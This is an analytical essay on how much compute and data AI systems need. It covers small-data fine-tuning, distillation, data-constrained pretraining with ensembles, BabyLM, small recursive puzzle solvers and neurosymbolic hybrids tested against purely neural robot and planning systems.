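No method can guarantee finding the shortest program, so these lengths are upper limits. Some adaptations were also much longer, and one pretrained model reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. Program length measures information rather than compute, and the half-kilobyte program still has to run a model with 32 billion parameters.

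Training on a small dataset helps with some problems much more than others. Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME problems into four levels of difficulty. About a thousand examples raised accuracy on medium problems from around 10% to 90%, but left it at about 25% on hard ones. On the hard problems, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples and leveled off near 65%, even for models trained on far larger datasets. Models that were trained with reinforcement learning or could run code exceeded that level. The jump on medium problems is partly a result of how Sun and colleagues defined the levels, which they did after seeing which problems similar models could solve.

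They also found that, with several attempts, models trained on a small dataset could solve about as many of the problems as R1. This fits the idea that the ability is present but unreliable over many steps.

Larger datasets from a stronger model probably teach something new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counted how many problems a model could solve given many attempts. Training on R1's solutions let models solve problems that their base model could not, but reinforcement learning did not. The paper attributes this to new patterns of reasoning, while *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes it to new knowledge in the stronger model's answers. In either case, the new ability came from another model, which also had to be trained.

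### Adding the cost of pretraining

Seven hours on an H100 is very little compute. The chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so s1's fine-tuning took no more than 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Qwen Team says that the Qwen2.5 series used 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of them, its pretraining took

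6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is at least 140,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. If n tasks share the base model, and each needs as much adaptation as s1, the compute per task is

3.5 × 10²⁴/n + 2.5 × 10¹⁹

| Tasks sharing the base | Pretraining per task (FLOP) | Total per task (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 140,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
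| 10 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Even when split across a thousand tasks, pretraining accounts for over 99% of the compute used per task. Adaptation accounts for the larger share only beyond about 140,000 tasks.

Choosing the examples also takes compute, and could take more than training on them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt them to discard the easy ones. If one attempt took 1,000 tokens, ten million attempts would take 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than five times the upper limit for s1's training.

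The adapted model also takes more compute to run because it reasons at length. When s1 achieved its best AIME score, it used an average of about 7,300 reasoning tokens per problem, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Running it on about 50,000 such problems takes as much compute as fine-tuning it did.

### Transfer between tables

Transfer with few examples also works outside language, where pretraining can take much less compute. Many practical predictions start from a table, for instance with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. The usual approach is to train a new model for each table. Researchers in Freiburg and Berlin developed TabPFN, a single pretrained network that takes a whole table as input and predicts the missing values in one pass. This is a form of in-context learning, with the table's rows as the examples.

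The first version, *TabPFN* (2022), handled up to 1,000 rows. On 18 small datasets, it did better than boosted trees, a standard method for tables, and about as well as systems that search automatically for the best model, at up to 230 times their speed. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit to 10,000 rows and reported that the new version beat all previous methods by a wide margin on datasets up to that size. *When Does Small Data Work?* (2026) notes that later releases raise the limit further.

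TabPFN learned from artificial tables, so nobody had to collect or label real data. A program generates a set of causal relationships, produces data from them and hides some of the values for TabPFN to predict. The 2025 version trained on about 130 million such tables, which took around two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. That is about 2,700 chip-hours, hundreds of times as many as s1's fine-tuning used, though on much slower chips. It is still a tiny fraction of what pretraining a large language model takes. A modest pretraining run can therefore be enough for a narrow but common kind of task, and many users can share the resulting model.

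The benefit of pretraining depends on how well it fits the new data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods were as accurate as pretrained models on medical data. Perhaps real clinical records differ too much from the artificial tables used for pretraining, or perhaps the older methods already extract most of the information in those records.

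### Distillation and the teacher's bill

Distillation transfers learning from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. The student may learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which carry more information than the correct word alone. It may instead train on text the teacher has written, as s1 did with Gemini's reasoning.

An early success of distillation was DistilBERT, a 2019 model trained to imitate Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. But training DistilBERT required BERT, so the two together took 103% of BERT's training compute. If twenty such models were distilled from BERT, the average would fall to 8% each, including BERT's own training. Distillation saves compute compared with training every small model from scratch to the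 same standard, but it cannot reduce the compute needed to train the first capable model.

A larger case from 2025 depended on two compute-intensive pretraining runs. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 examples from R1. According to scores collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, the resulting model reached 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 56.7% for s1. R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Qwen's.

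The distillation itself took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them with R1 took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training the student on them for one epoch took about 8 × 10²⁰, together around a three-thousandth of V3's pretraining. But the student also depended on R1's reinforcement learning and on two pretraining runs, V3's and that of its own base model. The two runs together took almost 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as the base model's alone. The student also remained somewhat weaker than its teacher, as did s1, which scored 56.7% on the AIME against 60.0% for the Gemini model. Developers therefore can't count on distillation to surpass the best existing model.

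### Many small specialists

If adapting a model takes so few resources, many small experts might replace one large generalist. Belova, Kansal and colleagues proposed this in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (March 2026). They would give each field its own small language model and train it on examples derived from explicit knowledge, such as a graph of medical facts or a formal language for proofs. A further small model would split up each question, send the parts to the right specialists and combine their answers. They expect the energy needed to run the system to be "orders of magnitude smaller", and small enough for a phone.

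The saving at run time is plausible for a question that one specialist can answer, since a model with 3 billion parameters uses about an eleventh of the compute per token of one with 32 billion. But if a question needs the coordinating model and three specialists, and each writes as much as the larger model would have, the saving shrinks to a factor of 2.7. The saving would be greater against a larger generalist, but the largest models no longer use all their parameters at once. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it already has some of the advantage that Belova and colleagues want from specialists.

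Training is a bigger problem for the proposal. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so pretraining eleven such specialists separately would take more compute than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Belova and colleagues would use much smaller, better datasets. But the small datasets in the s1 and LIMO studies worked because the model already had broad pretraining, and fine-tuning the weaker Qwen1.5 on LIMO's 817 examples gave poor results. Somebody would also have to build and maintain the explicit knowledge for each field, which would replace some of the compute with human work.

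Separate specialists may also miss gains that carry over from one field to another, because training a mathematics model cannot improve a chemistry model that shares nothing with it. The LIMO model's score on a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry rose from 48.0% to 66.7% after training only on mathematics. It also improved on Chinese exams, although none of its 817 training problems were in Chinese.

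The proposal looks better if all the specialists start from one small pretrained model and differ only in their LoRA matrices. Adding a specialist for a new field would then take little compute, and the system could still save compute at run time. But this version, like s1, LIMO and the distilled models, would depend on the compute used to pretrain its base model.

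## Experiments in training from scratch on little data

Pretraining took nearly all the compute behind the adapted models, so any large saving would have to come from pretraining. Several groups have tried to pretrain language models on much less text than usual. Their methods cut the text needed by factors of about 1.3 to 13, but nearly all use more compute to do so.

### Pretraining with no limit on compute

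The amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. Kim and colleagues concluded that developers will eventually have more compute than they can use on new text. They asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text could get with unlimited compute.

With standard settings, training for more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorized the text. The best loss with these settings was about 3.75.

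Most of the remedy was stronger weight decay, the penalty on large parameter values. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual, for the two largest. They also retuned the number of passes, to 8 or 16 depending on the model. The loss then fell steadily with size:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, an infinitely large model would only reach 3.43, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within about 0.04 of that. The trained 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much data.

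Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 by averaging the predictions of an ensemble of models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the limit for a single model of any size. Training the three took about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only 30% more than training the one large model.

One explanation they cite is that data often contain several clues to the right answer. A single network tends to rely on one, while separately trained networks pick up different ones. This may also be why the best settings for a single model differ from those for an ensemble. Doubling the passes and halving the weight decay made each member memorize more, but lowered the limit for an infinite ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27.

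With infinitely many models, each infinitely large, the estimated loss is 3.17. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rises from 2.4% with the standard recipe to 4.2%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match this. That estimate is fragile because it comes from fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

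When the experiments were repeated with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell with more data at nearly the same rate under every recipe, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that continues, the new methods reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale, as we would expect if every learner faces the same long tail of rare patterns.

An ensemble of eight also takes eight times the compute to run, but distillation avoids most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter student model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained normally. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size. Even a student that learned from a single teacher of its own size did better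 than its teacher, with a loss of about 3.43.

Their largest data saving came from continued training of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving, but some of it reflects poor settings in the comparison, because the single model used the original training settings. Using smaller batches (fewer examples per update) had already raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, closing nearly half of the gap to the 73-billion-token run.

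### What the saved data cost in compute

We can estimate the compute with the 6 × N × D rule. Training eight models with 300 million parameters for 16 passes over 200 million tokens takes

6 × 300 million × 200 million × 16 × 8 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

If 5.17 times as much text were available, training one such model on all of it once would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ensemble takes about 25 times as much compute.

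This is only an illustration, because the factor of 5.17 applies in the infinite limit, which eight small models don't reach. Training them also probably took more compute than this. The ensemble used for distillation had a loss of 3.32, below the 3.34 limit for members trained for 16 passes, so its members were probably trained for 32.

The five larger models give a fairer comparison because their 3.75-fold data saving was measured. If each made 16 passes, as the group's rule of doubling implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 21 times as much as training one such model for a single pass over 3.75 times the data. But the standard recipe also repeats its data, and if it needed eight passes to get its best result, the ratio would fall below three. The amount of extra compute is therefore uncertain, but in this case saving data still increased the compute.

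The mathematics experiment may be an exception. If each of the eight models made two passes over its data, they would process 64 billion tokens in total, slightly fewer than the 73 billion in the full run. With four passes, the total would be 128 billion. Either way, the models had already gone through Llama's pretraining.

### Larger and longer runs in 2026

Later experiments support the main findings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* finds that a weight decay of 1.0 reduces its measure of overfitting by about 70%. It also finds that, after a certain number of passes over the data, using extra compute to train a larger model helps more than using it for further passes.

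Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why ensembles help. For a simplified model trained to minimize squared error, they split the error of an ensemble of E members into two parts:

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error)/E

Every member of the ensemble makes the shared error, which comes mainly from the limited data. The rest of the error differs between members, so averaging reduces it. If a single model's error is 1.0 and the shared part is 0.6, four models bring the error down to 0.7, and more models cannot bring it below 0.6. In the theory, the part that averaging reduces is also the part that grows when training goes on too long, so a larger ensemble can usefully train for longer.

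In language-model tests by Yang and colleagues, an ensemble of four small models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide, for the same training compute. Ensembles therefore look like a good use of compute once data have run out. But Yang and colleagues trained every model for the same number of passes over the data, and larger models start to overfit sooner, so the wide model may have been trained past its lowest loss.

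In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens. Min's main change was to use smaller batches. An update based on fewer examples is noisier, and the noise seems to discourage memorizing. With a billion tokens of text, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977, and the best number of passes rose from 8 to 20. Cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, along with two changes to how the model handles its vocabulary, lowered the loss to 2.946 after 32 passes, four times as many as the original 8.

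Small batches also make training slow, because each update has to wait for the previous one and a small batch leaves less work to share among chips. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which would need 214 passes over the data and 340 million updates. This would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 chips. By the usual rule, it would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4.2 × 10²⁴ for a single pass. Min calls the example illustrative because it goes thousands of times beyond the data tested.

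Min's results include one real compute saving. With enough training time, a small batch on 16 chips reached a lower loss than a larger batch on 64 chips did in the same time. Developers who repeat their data may therefore be wasting hardware by using large batches.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took repetition furthest in *q0*, where they trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens. They built an ensemble by saving a copy of the model every two passes through the data, then raising the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution, rather than training each member from scratch. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. The method needed only 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256, which saved a good deal of compute.

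By their measure, the method used data 12 times as efficiently as the baseline after 256 passes and 12.9 times as efficiently after 960. Going from 12 to 12.9 took almost four times the compute. The 960 passes took about 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the compute used to run earlier copies as teachers. Their best 256-pass system also averages 128 saved copies each time it runs, though 16 copies do nearly as well. The 12.9 figure is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because the two groups used different baselines.

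Other methods change the training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes training on each passage twice, once intact and once with random words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it requires processing a second version of every passage. Larger models, which have more capacity to memorize, improved the most.

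In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an outside model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the training data had the same effect as using 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of a document instead raised it to 1.80.

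The rewrites average 708 tokens, so producing them took at least 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is more than our estimate for the eight-model ensemble, even without counting Llama's pretraining, which used far more text than the student saw. The group argues that the gains do not come only from Llama's knowledge, and that a model might one day rewrite its own training data. In this experiment, though, the student's training drew on Llama as well as the 200 million tokens.

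### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge has compared ways of training language models on little text since 2023. Teams train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might encounter. The organizers provide a collection that includes speech to children, dialogue, children's stories and film subtitles.

In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, teams that made more passes over the data got better results, which favored those with more compute. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers then limited the total words a model could train on, counting repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and a billion in the larger. Their baselines were a standard GPT-2 design and the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit. The table shows average scores on language tasks.

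| System | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner | 58.3 | 58.4 |

The 2025 winner in the smaller track, AMLM-Hard-Decay, is trained to fill in words hidden from its training text, with a focus on the words that are hardest for it to predict. It slightly beat GPT-BERT. The winner in the larger track, Simple Diffusion, also learns by restoring hidden words, but scored well below GPT-BERT. Separate prizes for resembling human readers and learners went to MoEP in the smaller track and CLASS-IT in the larger.

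With the limit in place, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and scores in either text track. They found one only in a track where models could learn from a larger teacher model. Good design can evidently matter more than compute when models train on the same amount of text. But this is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter, because the limit removed the simplest way to improve scores with more compute, and the two text tracks had only 15 and 7 entries.

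Some of the models in the challenge came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, but they did much worse than people on tasks that require understanding a passage. Charpentier and colleagues tried replacing fine-tuning with instructions in the prompt, but found that the models had been trained on too little text for reliable in-context learning. They cite research in which the mechanism needed for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model trained on 100 million words may therefore learn grammar well without gaining the in-context learning that makes large pretrained models so easy to adapt.

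Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a 2026 round with an additional track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry in the smaller track, gives the same limits of 10 million words of training text and 100 million words read, counting repeats. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit FLOP, so a team can do more computation on each word, for instance by running it through the same layers several times.

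### Small recursive networks for puzzles

Networks that reuse their layers in this way, called recursive networks, can do a lot of computation with few parameters. In 2025, two of them were competitive with much larger language models on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of François Chollet's grid puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and scored about 40% on the public test puzzles. ARC Prize measured 32% on puzzles it keeps private, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

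Both learned from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles, but their training used up to a thousand versions of each, made by rotating, reflecting and recoloring the grids. During testing, the network also solves many versions of the same puzzle, and the system picks the most common answers.

ARC Prize tested which parts of HRM mattered. Wang and colleagues had built it with brain-inspired slow and fast modules, but an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well. Repeatedly refining a draft answer made a large difference, especially in training. Using about 300 versions of each puzzle worked nearly as well as using a thousand. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles, and little transferred from others.

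These results can extend only so far, because HRM and TRM learn a separate label for each puzzle during training. A new puzzle therefore requires more training, even though it comes with its own examples. Both also use separately trained networks for Sudoku and mazes. Small networks can still take substantial compute to train. According to the instructions published with TRM's code, training for ARC-AGI-1 takes about three days on four H100 chips, or about 290 chip-hours. That is about 40 times as many as it took to fine-tune s1, a model with over 4,000 times as many parameters.

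A newer model, BDH-CQ, avoids the retraining. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 that it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The claim comes from *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), most of whose co-authors work at Pathway, the company that developed the model. BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters, which don't change when it solves a puzzle. It reads the puzzle's examples into a memory and works on the answer over repeated steps without writing out its reasoning. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced this score without access to the model's parameters.

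Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an H200 chip, or about $0.0007 at $3 an hour. The comparison model, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 a puzzle, or about $0.008 after OpenAI cut its prices by 80%. The price cut alone reduced the claimed cost advantage from 57 times to 11. Both figures compare an estimated hardware cost with a retail price, which has to cover more than the chip, and the cheaper system was also less accurate.

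BDH-CQ may well need very little compute to run, but Engdahl and colleagues do not disclose how they trained it, so we cannot tell whether it saved any training compute. Its training data included several public collections of ARC-style puzzles as well as private ones. This makes it a specialist, while GPT-5.6 Luna can also do other kinds of tasks, such as writing emails.

Engdahl and colleagues also made new puzzles after training to see which rules BDH-CQ could extend. It copied patterns and extended lines perfectly, even over longer distances than in the examples. Given examples of sorting two to four bars by height, it sorted five bars almost perfectly but eight bars correctly in only 1 of 24 cases. With an eight-bar example added, it still solved only about half. A short sorting program would handle any number of bars, so Marcus's old complaint about generalization applies much more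 to this small network than to the largest models. Engdahl and colleagues suggest extending the design to language and mathematics, but their evidence so far comes from grids.

### Two hours of play

Game-playing programs have made the largest data savings. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned each Atari game from the equivalent of 38 days of play. Researchers now commonly limit programs to about two hours of play, or 100,000 moves, which is similar to the practice time of the human testers used for comparison. EfficientZero V2 works within this limit.

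Such programs need less experience because they reuse it. BBF, a 2023 program that reached roughly human level overall on a standard set of 26 games, makes eight updates for every move it plays, each based on 32 stored moves. It therefore trains on each move 256 times on average, compared with about eight times for DQN.

DQN processed about 400 million stored moves per game and BBF about 26 million. Although BBF cut play 500-fold, it cut the number of moves processed only 16-fold. Its much larger network needs dozens of times as much computation per move, so its total compute was probably higher than DQN's.

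Imagined play adds still more computation. EfficientZero, the 2021 predecessor of V2, made 120,000 updates on batches of 256 positions, or about 31 million positions. For nearly every position, it searched through 50 imagined moves to work out what it should have played. In total, it searched through at least 1.5 billion imagined moves for 100,000 real ones.

These programs do not gain general knowledge, because each normally starts from scratch with every new game. Using more computation to reduce the amount of play needed also makes less sense for Atari, where a simulator can supply more play very cheaply. It is more useful for a physical robot, because an extra hour of computation usually costs much less than an extra hour of supervised practice and does not risk damaging the robot.

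## Experiments that set hybrid systems against purely neural ones

Much of the evidence comparing hybrids directly with purely neural systems also involves robots. In five studies from 2026, the hybrids usually succeeded more often, and some used far less energy. The savings were largest when explicit rules covered nearly the whole task, and they shrank or disappeared when a large network still handled most of it.

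### The Tufts robot study

Duggan and colleagues built their Towers of Hanoi test in a simulator, with numbered blocks instead of disks and three platforms instead of rods. Both kinds of system received the same two camera views and the arm's position.

Duggan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of π0 on the 300 demonstrations, which comprised 150 complete three-block games and 150 that began from random legal positions. The end-to-end version received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the moves itself. The planner-guided version received one short command at a time, such as a command to pick up the blue block. In testing, these commands always came from an optimal plan.

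The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of single moves, none of which showed a solved puzzle. An object detector estimated each block's 3D position, and small networks learned to move the gripper relative to the block.

| Measure | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
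| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |
| Energy per four-block attempt | 5.77 kJ | 4.96 kJ | 1.44 kJ |

Duggan and colleagues say they averaged the test results over 50 attempts, although 95% of 50 is not a whole number.

The end-to-end VLA took about 81 times as much energy to train as the hybrid and almost 10 times as much per three-block attempt. The VLA also failed in about two attempts out of three, so it used 27 times as much energy per solved puzzle (about 23 kJ against 0.87 kJ, found by dividing energy per attempt by success rate). The four-block energy figures make the VLAs look better than they were, because the simulator stopped any attempt that went 750 steps without progress, and attempts that failed early therefore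 used little energy.

The running-energy comparison also depends on whether we count the graphics chip's idle power. The hybrid did not need a graphics chip to run, and Duggan and colleagues list its graphics power as zero. But the chip in their computer draws about 25 watts when idle, more than the 19.4 watts they count for the hybrid. Including the idle chip would reduce the tenfold advantage to about fourfold, though a robot built for the hybrid could leave the chip out.

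### Why the hybrid won

The planner's knowledge of the solution does not explain the three-block result, because the planner-guided VLA also had an optimal plan and never finished a game. According to Duggan and colleagues, the VLAs failed mainly in carrying out moves. They often missed a block, tried again and still did not reach the right position. These are errors of movement rather than reasoning, although Marcus saw the result as support for Apple's findings on reasoning.

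A simple calculation shows how much single moves matter. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves, so if each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole game succeeds with probability p⁷:

- End-to-end VLA: 0.87⁷ is about 38%, and the measured rate was 34%.
- Planner-guided VLA: 0.596⁷ is about 3%, and the measured rate was 0%.
- Hybrid: 0.99⁷ is about 93%, and the measured rate was 95%.

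The difference in reliability on single moves is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the three-block gap. The close fit is partly luck, because the moves were not independent. Many of the end-to-end VLA's attempts failed within the first two moves, and most of those that got further finished the task.

The planner did matter with four blocks, which take 15 moves. By the same calculation, the end-to-end VLA should have solved about 12% of these games, but it solved none. Both VLAs seemed to repeat the three-block game they had learned. They carried the top block towards the right-hand platform, although the first move in a four-block game has to be to the middle one. The planner-guided VLA did this even though its command specified the middle platform. The hybrid could plan for a tower it had not been trained on, and its controllers were reliable enough to finish most games.

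The planner-guided VLA, itself a hybrid, did worse than the purely neural version even on single moves. This surprised Duggan and colleagues, because splitting up tasks had helped in the original work on π0. They suggest that each type of command covered too many different movements for the model to learn precisely, while the end-to-end version partly memorized one complete game.

Duggan and colleagues did not test a small neural system without a planner, so we cannot tell how much of the energy saving came from the symbolic planner. The hybrid also had much smaller networks, a detector for these particular blocks, and separate controllers for short movements. If a three-block puzzle always starts and ends the same way, the same controllers could follow a fixed list of seven moves without a planner. This would work just as well and use almost the same energy. The planner added the ability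 to find the right list of moves for a new puzzle.

A poor training setting may also have lowered the VLAs' performance. The standard software converted the arm's target positions into relative movements, but the demonstrations already contained relative movements. Duggan and colleagues left the setting on, but say that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

They also tested whether a general model could replace the planner. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal and an explanation of the rules. It produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 cases and an invalid one in the other eight, taking about a minute per plan. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. OpenAI has since released several models stronger than GPT-5. A person may therefore only need to explain the rules in plain English, but the planning then depends on a large pretrained model.

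People had to label the transitions used to produce the hybrid's rules, and their labor could easily cost more than the electricity the hybrid saved in training. Training the VLA used 68.5 MJ, or about 19 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than $3 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The running cost matters more for a robot that works all day. Each version needed about 40 hours of fine-tuning for this one puzzle, not counting π0's shared pretraining.

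### Sending each question to the right solver

Besides using a planner, a system can avoid using a neural network by recognizing questions that an ordinary program can answer. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) tried this in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, without a graphics chip. Velasquez also led the paper that presented neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws.

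The test had 100 questions, 25 each in arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. A router replaces each word and symbol in a question with one of 12 broad types, such as number, operator or command. It then checks whether the sequence fits a pattern it has learned for one of the four subjects, which takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to ordinary programs that answer in 1 to 11 milliseconds. It sends word problems to Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

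Sadhu and colleagues report that the router reached 98.3% accuracy when the language model could write up to 512 tokens. They report a 2.8-fold energy saving over the best competing method in a different setting, where the model could write only 30 tokens.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy on word problems | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens | 98.3% | 93% | 141.3 mWh |
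| Router, up to 30 tokens | 78.0% | 12% | 33.1 mWh |
| Program-of-Thought | 72.0% | 88% | 94.7 mWh |
| Tool-calling agent | 58.7% | 5% | 75.0 mWh |
| Phi-4-mini alone, up to 30 tokens | 37.3% | 8% | 75.0 mWh |

At its most accurate setting, the router used about 1.5 times as much energy as Program-of-Thought, in which Phi-4-mini writes a short Python program and the computer runs it. Program-of-Thought is also a hybrid, so the main comparison is between two hybrids. When Sadhu and colleagues tested the language model alone, they limited it to 12 or 30 tokens, so their results do not show how the router compares with a purely neural system that has enough tokens to reason.

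Almost all of the router's energy goes to word problems, each of which takes over two minutes at the higher limit. If the other questions use almost none, the router's average of 141.3 mWh per question means about 565 mWh per word problem. The router would then use more energy than Program-of-Thought whenever more than about one question in six was a word problem. This assumes that Program-of-Thought always uses its average of 94.7 mWh, but its energy use probably varies with the subject too.

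The test also made routing easy. The arithmetic and algebra questions came from one dataset, the logic questions from a second, and the word problems from a third, so their wording differed clearly. Hand-written patterns also sorted them perfectly. Sadhu and colleagues built their logic program for the style of question in the logic dataset. Program-of-Thought got only 16% of those questions right, but it averaged 91% on the other three subjects, compared with 98% for the router at the higher limit.

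### Planning household tasks

The household study compares hybrids with purely neural systems more directly. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters in two simulated homes, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. The tasks included putting objects in a dishwasher and heating or cleaning an item before putting it away.

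The model first looks around the home and records the facts it needs, such as which container holds an object. It then writes a plan, while a program that encodes the rules of the simulated world blocks any next token that could not continue a legal action. For example, the plan cannot take an apple out of a closed fridge. A tree search compares possible plans by how close they come to the goal. Each action is a whole step, such as opening a container, so these agents avoid the grasping problem that accounted for much of the Tufts result.

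| System | VirtualHome, 200 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with the 4-billion model | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Hybrid with the 27-billion model | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| 4-billion model alone | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 27-billion model alone | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone, extended reasoning | 87.2% | 55.0% |

With the rules and search, the 4-billion-parameter model did much better than the 27-billion-parameter model alone, and it needs about a seventh as much compute per token. Albinhassan and colleagues also found that the hybrid generated up to 4 times fewer tokens than models of the same size that planned by reasoning at length from the same recorded facts. It used up to 5.6 times fewer images than models that chose each action from a new picture.

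The token counts exclude the search program's work, which could take up to 250 seconds per task, so they show a saving in the neural part but do not measure total compute. The 4-billion-parameter hybrid was clearly better than Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger neural model, in ALFWorld, but the difference between them in VirtualHome was not statistically significant.

Testing the rules and the search separately suggests why. In VirtualHome, the 27-billion-parameter model reached about 99% with either one alone. In ALFWorld, each alone gave about 30%, and both together gave 95.5%. The longest successful plans had eight actions in VirtualHome and 30 in ALFWorld. The rules ensure that every action in a long plan is allowed, but not that the plan reaches the goal. Without the rules, the search wastes time on impossible actions.

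Albinhassan and colleagues gave the hybrid a lot of knowledge in advance, including a formal description of what every action requires and changes. A program translated the goals from the formal notes that came with each test. A standard planner could use the same rules, starting facts and goal to search for a plan without a language model. This might have saved more compute than their method, but they did not test it, and all their planning tests ran a Qwen model.

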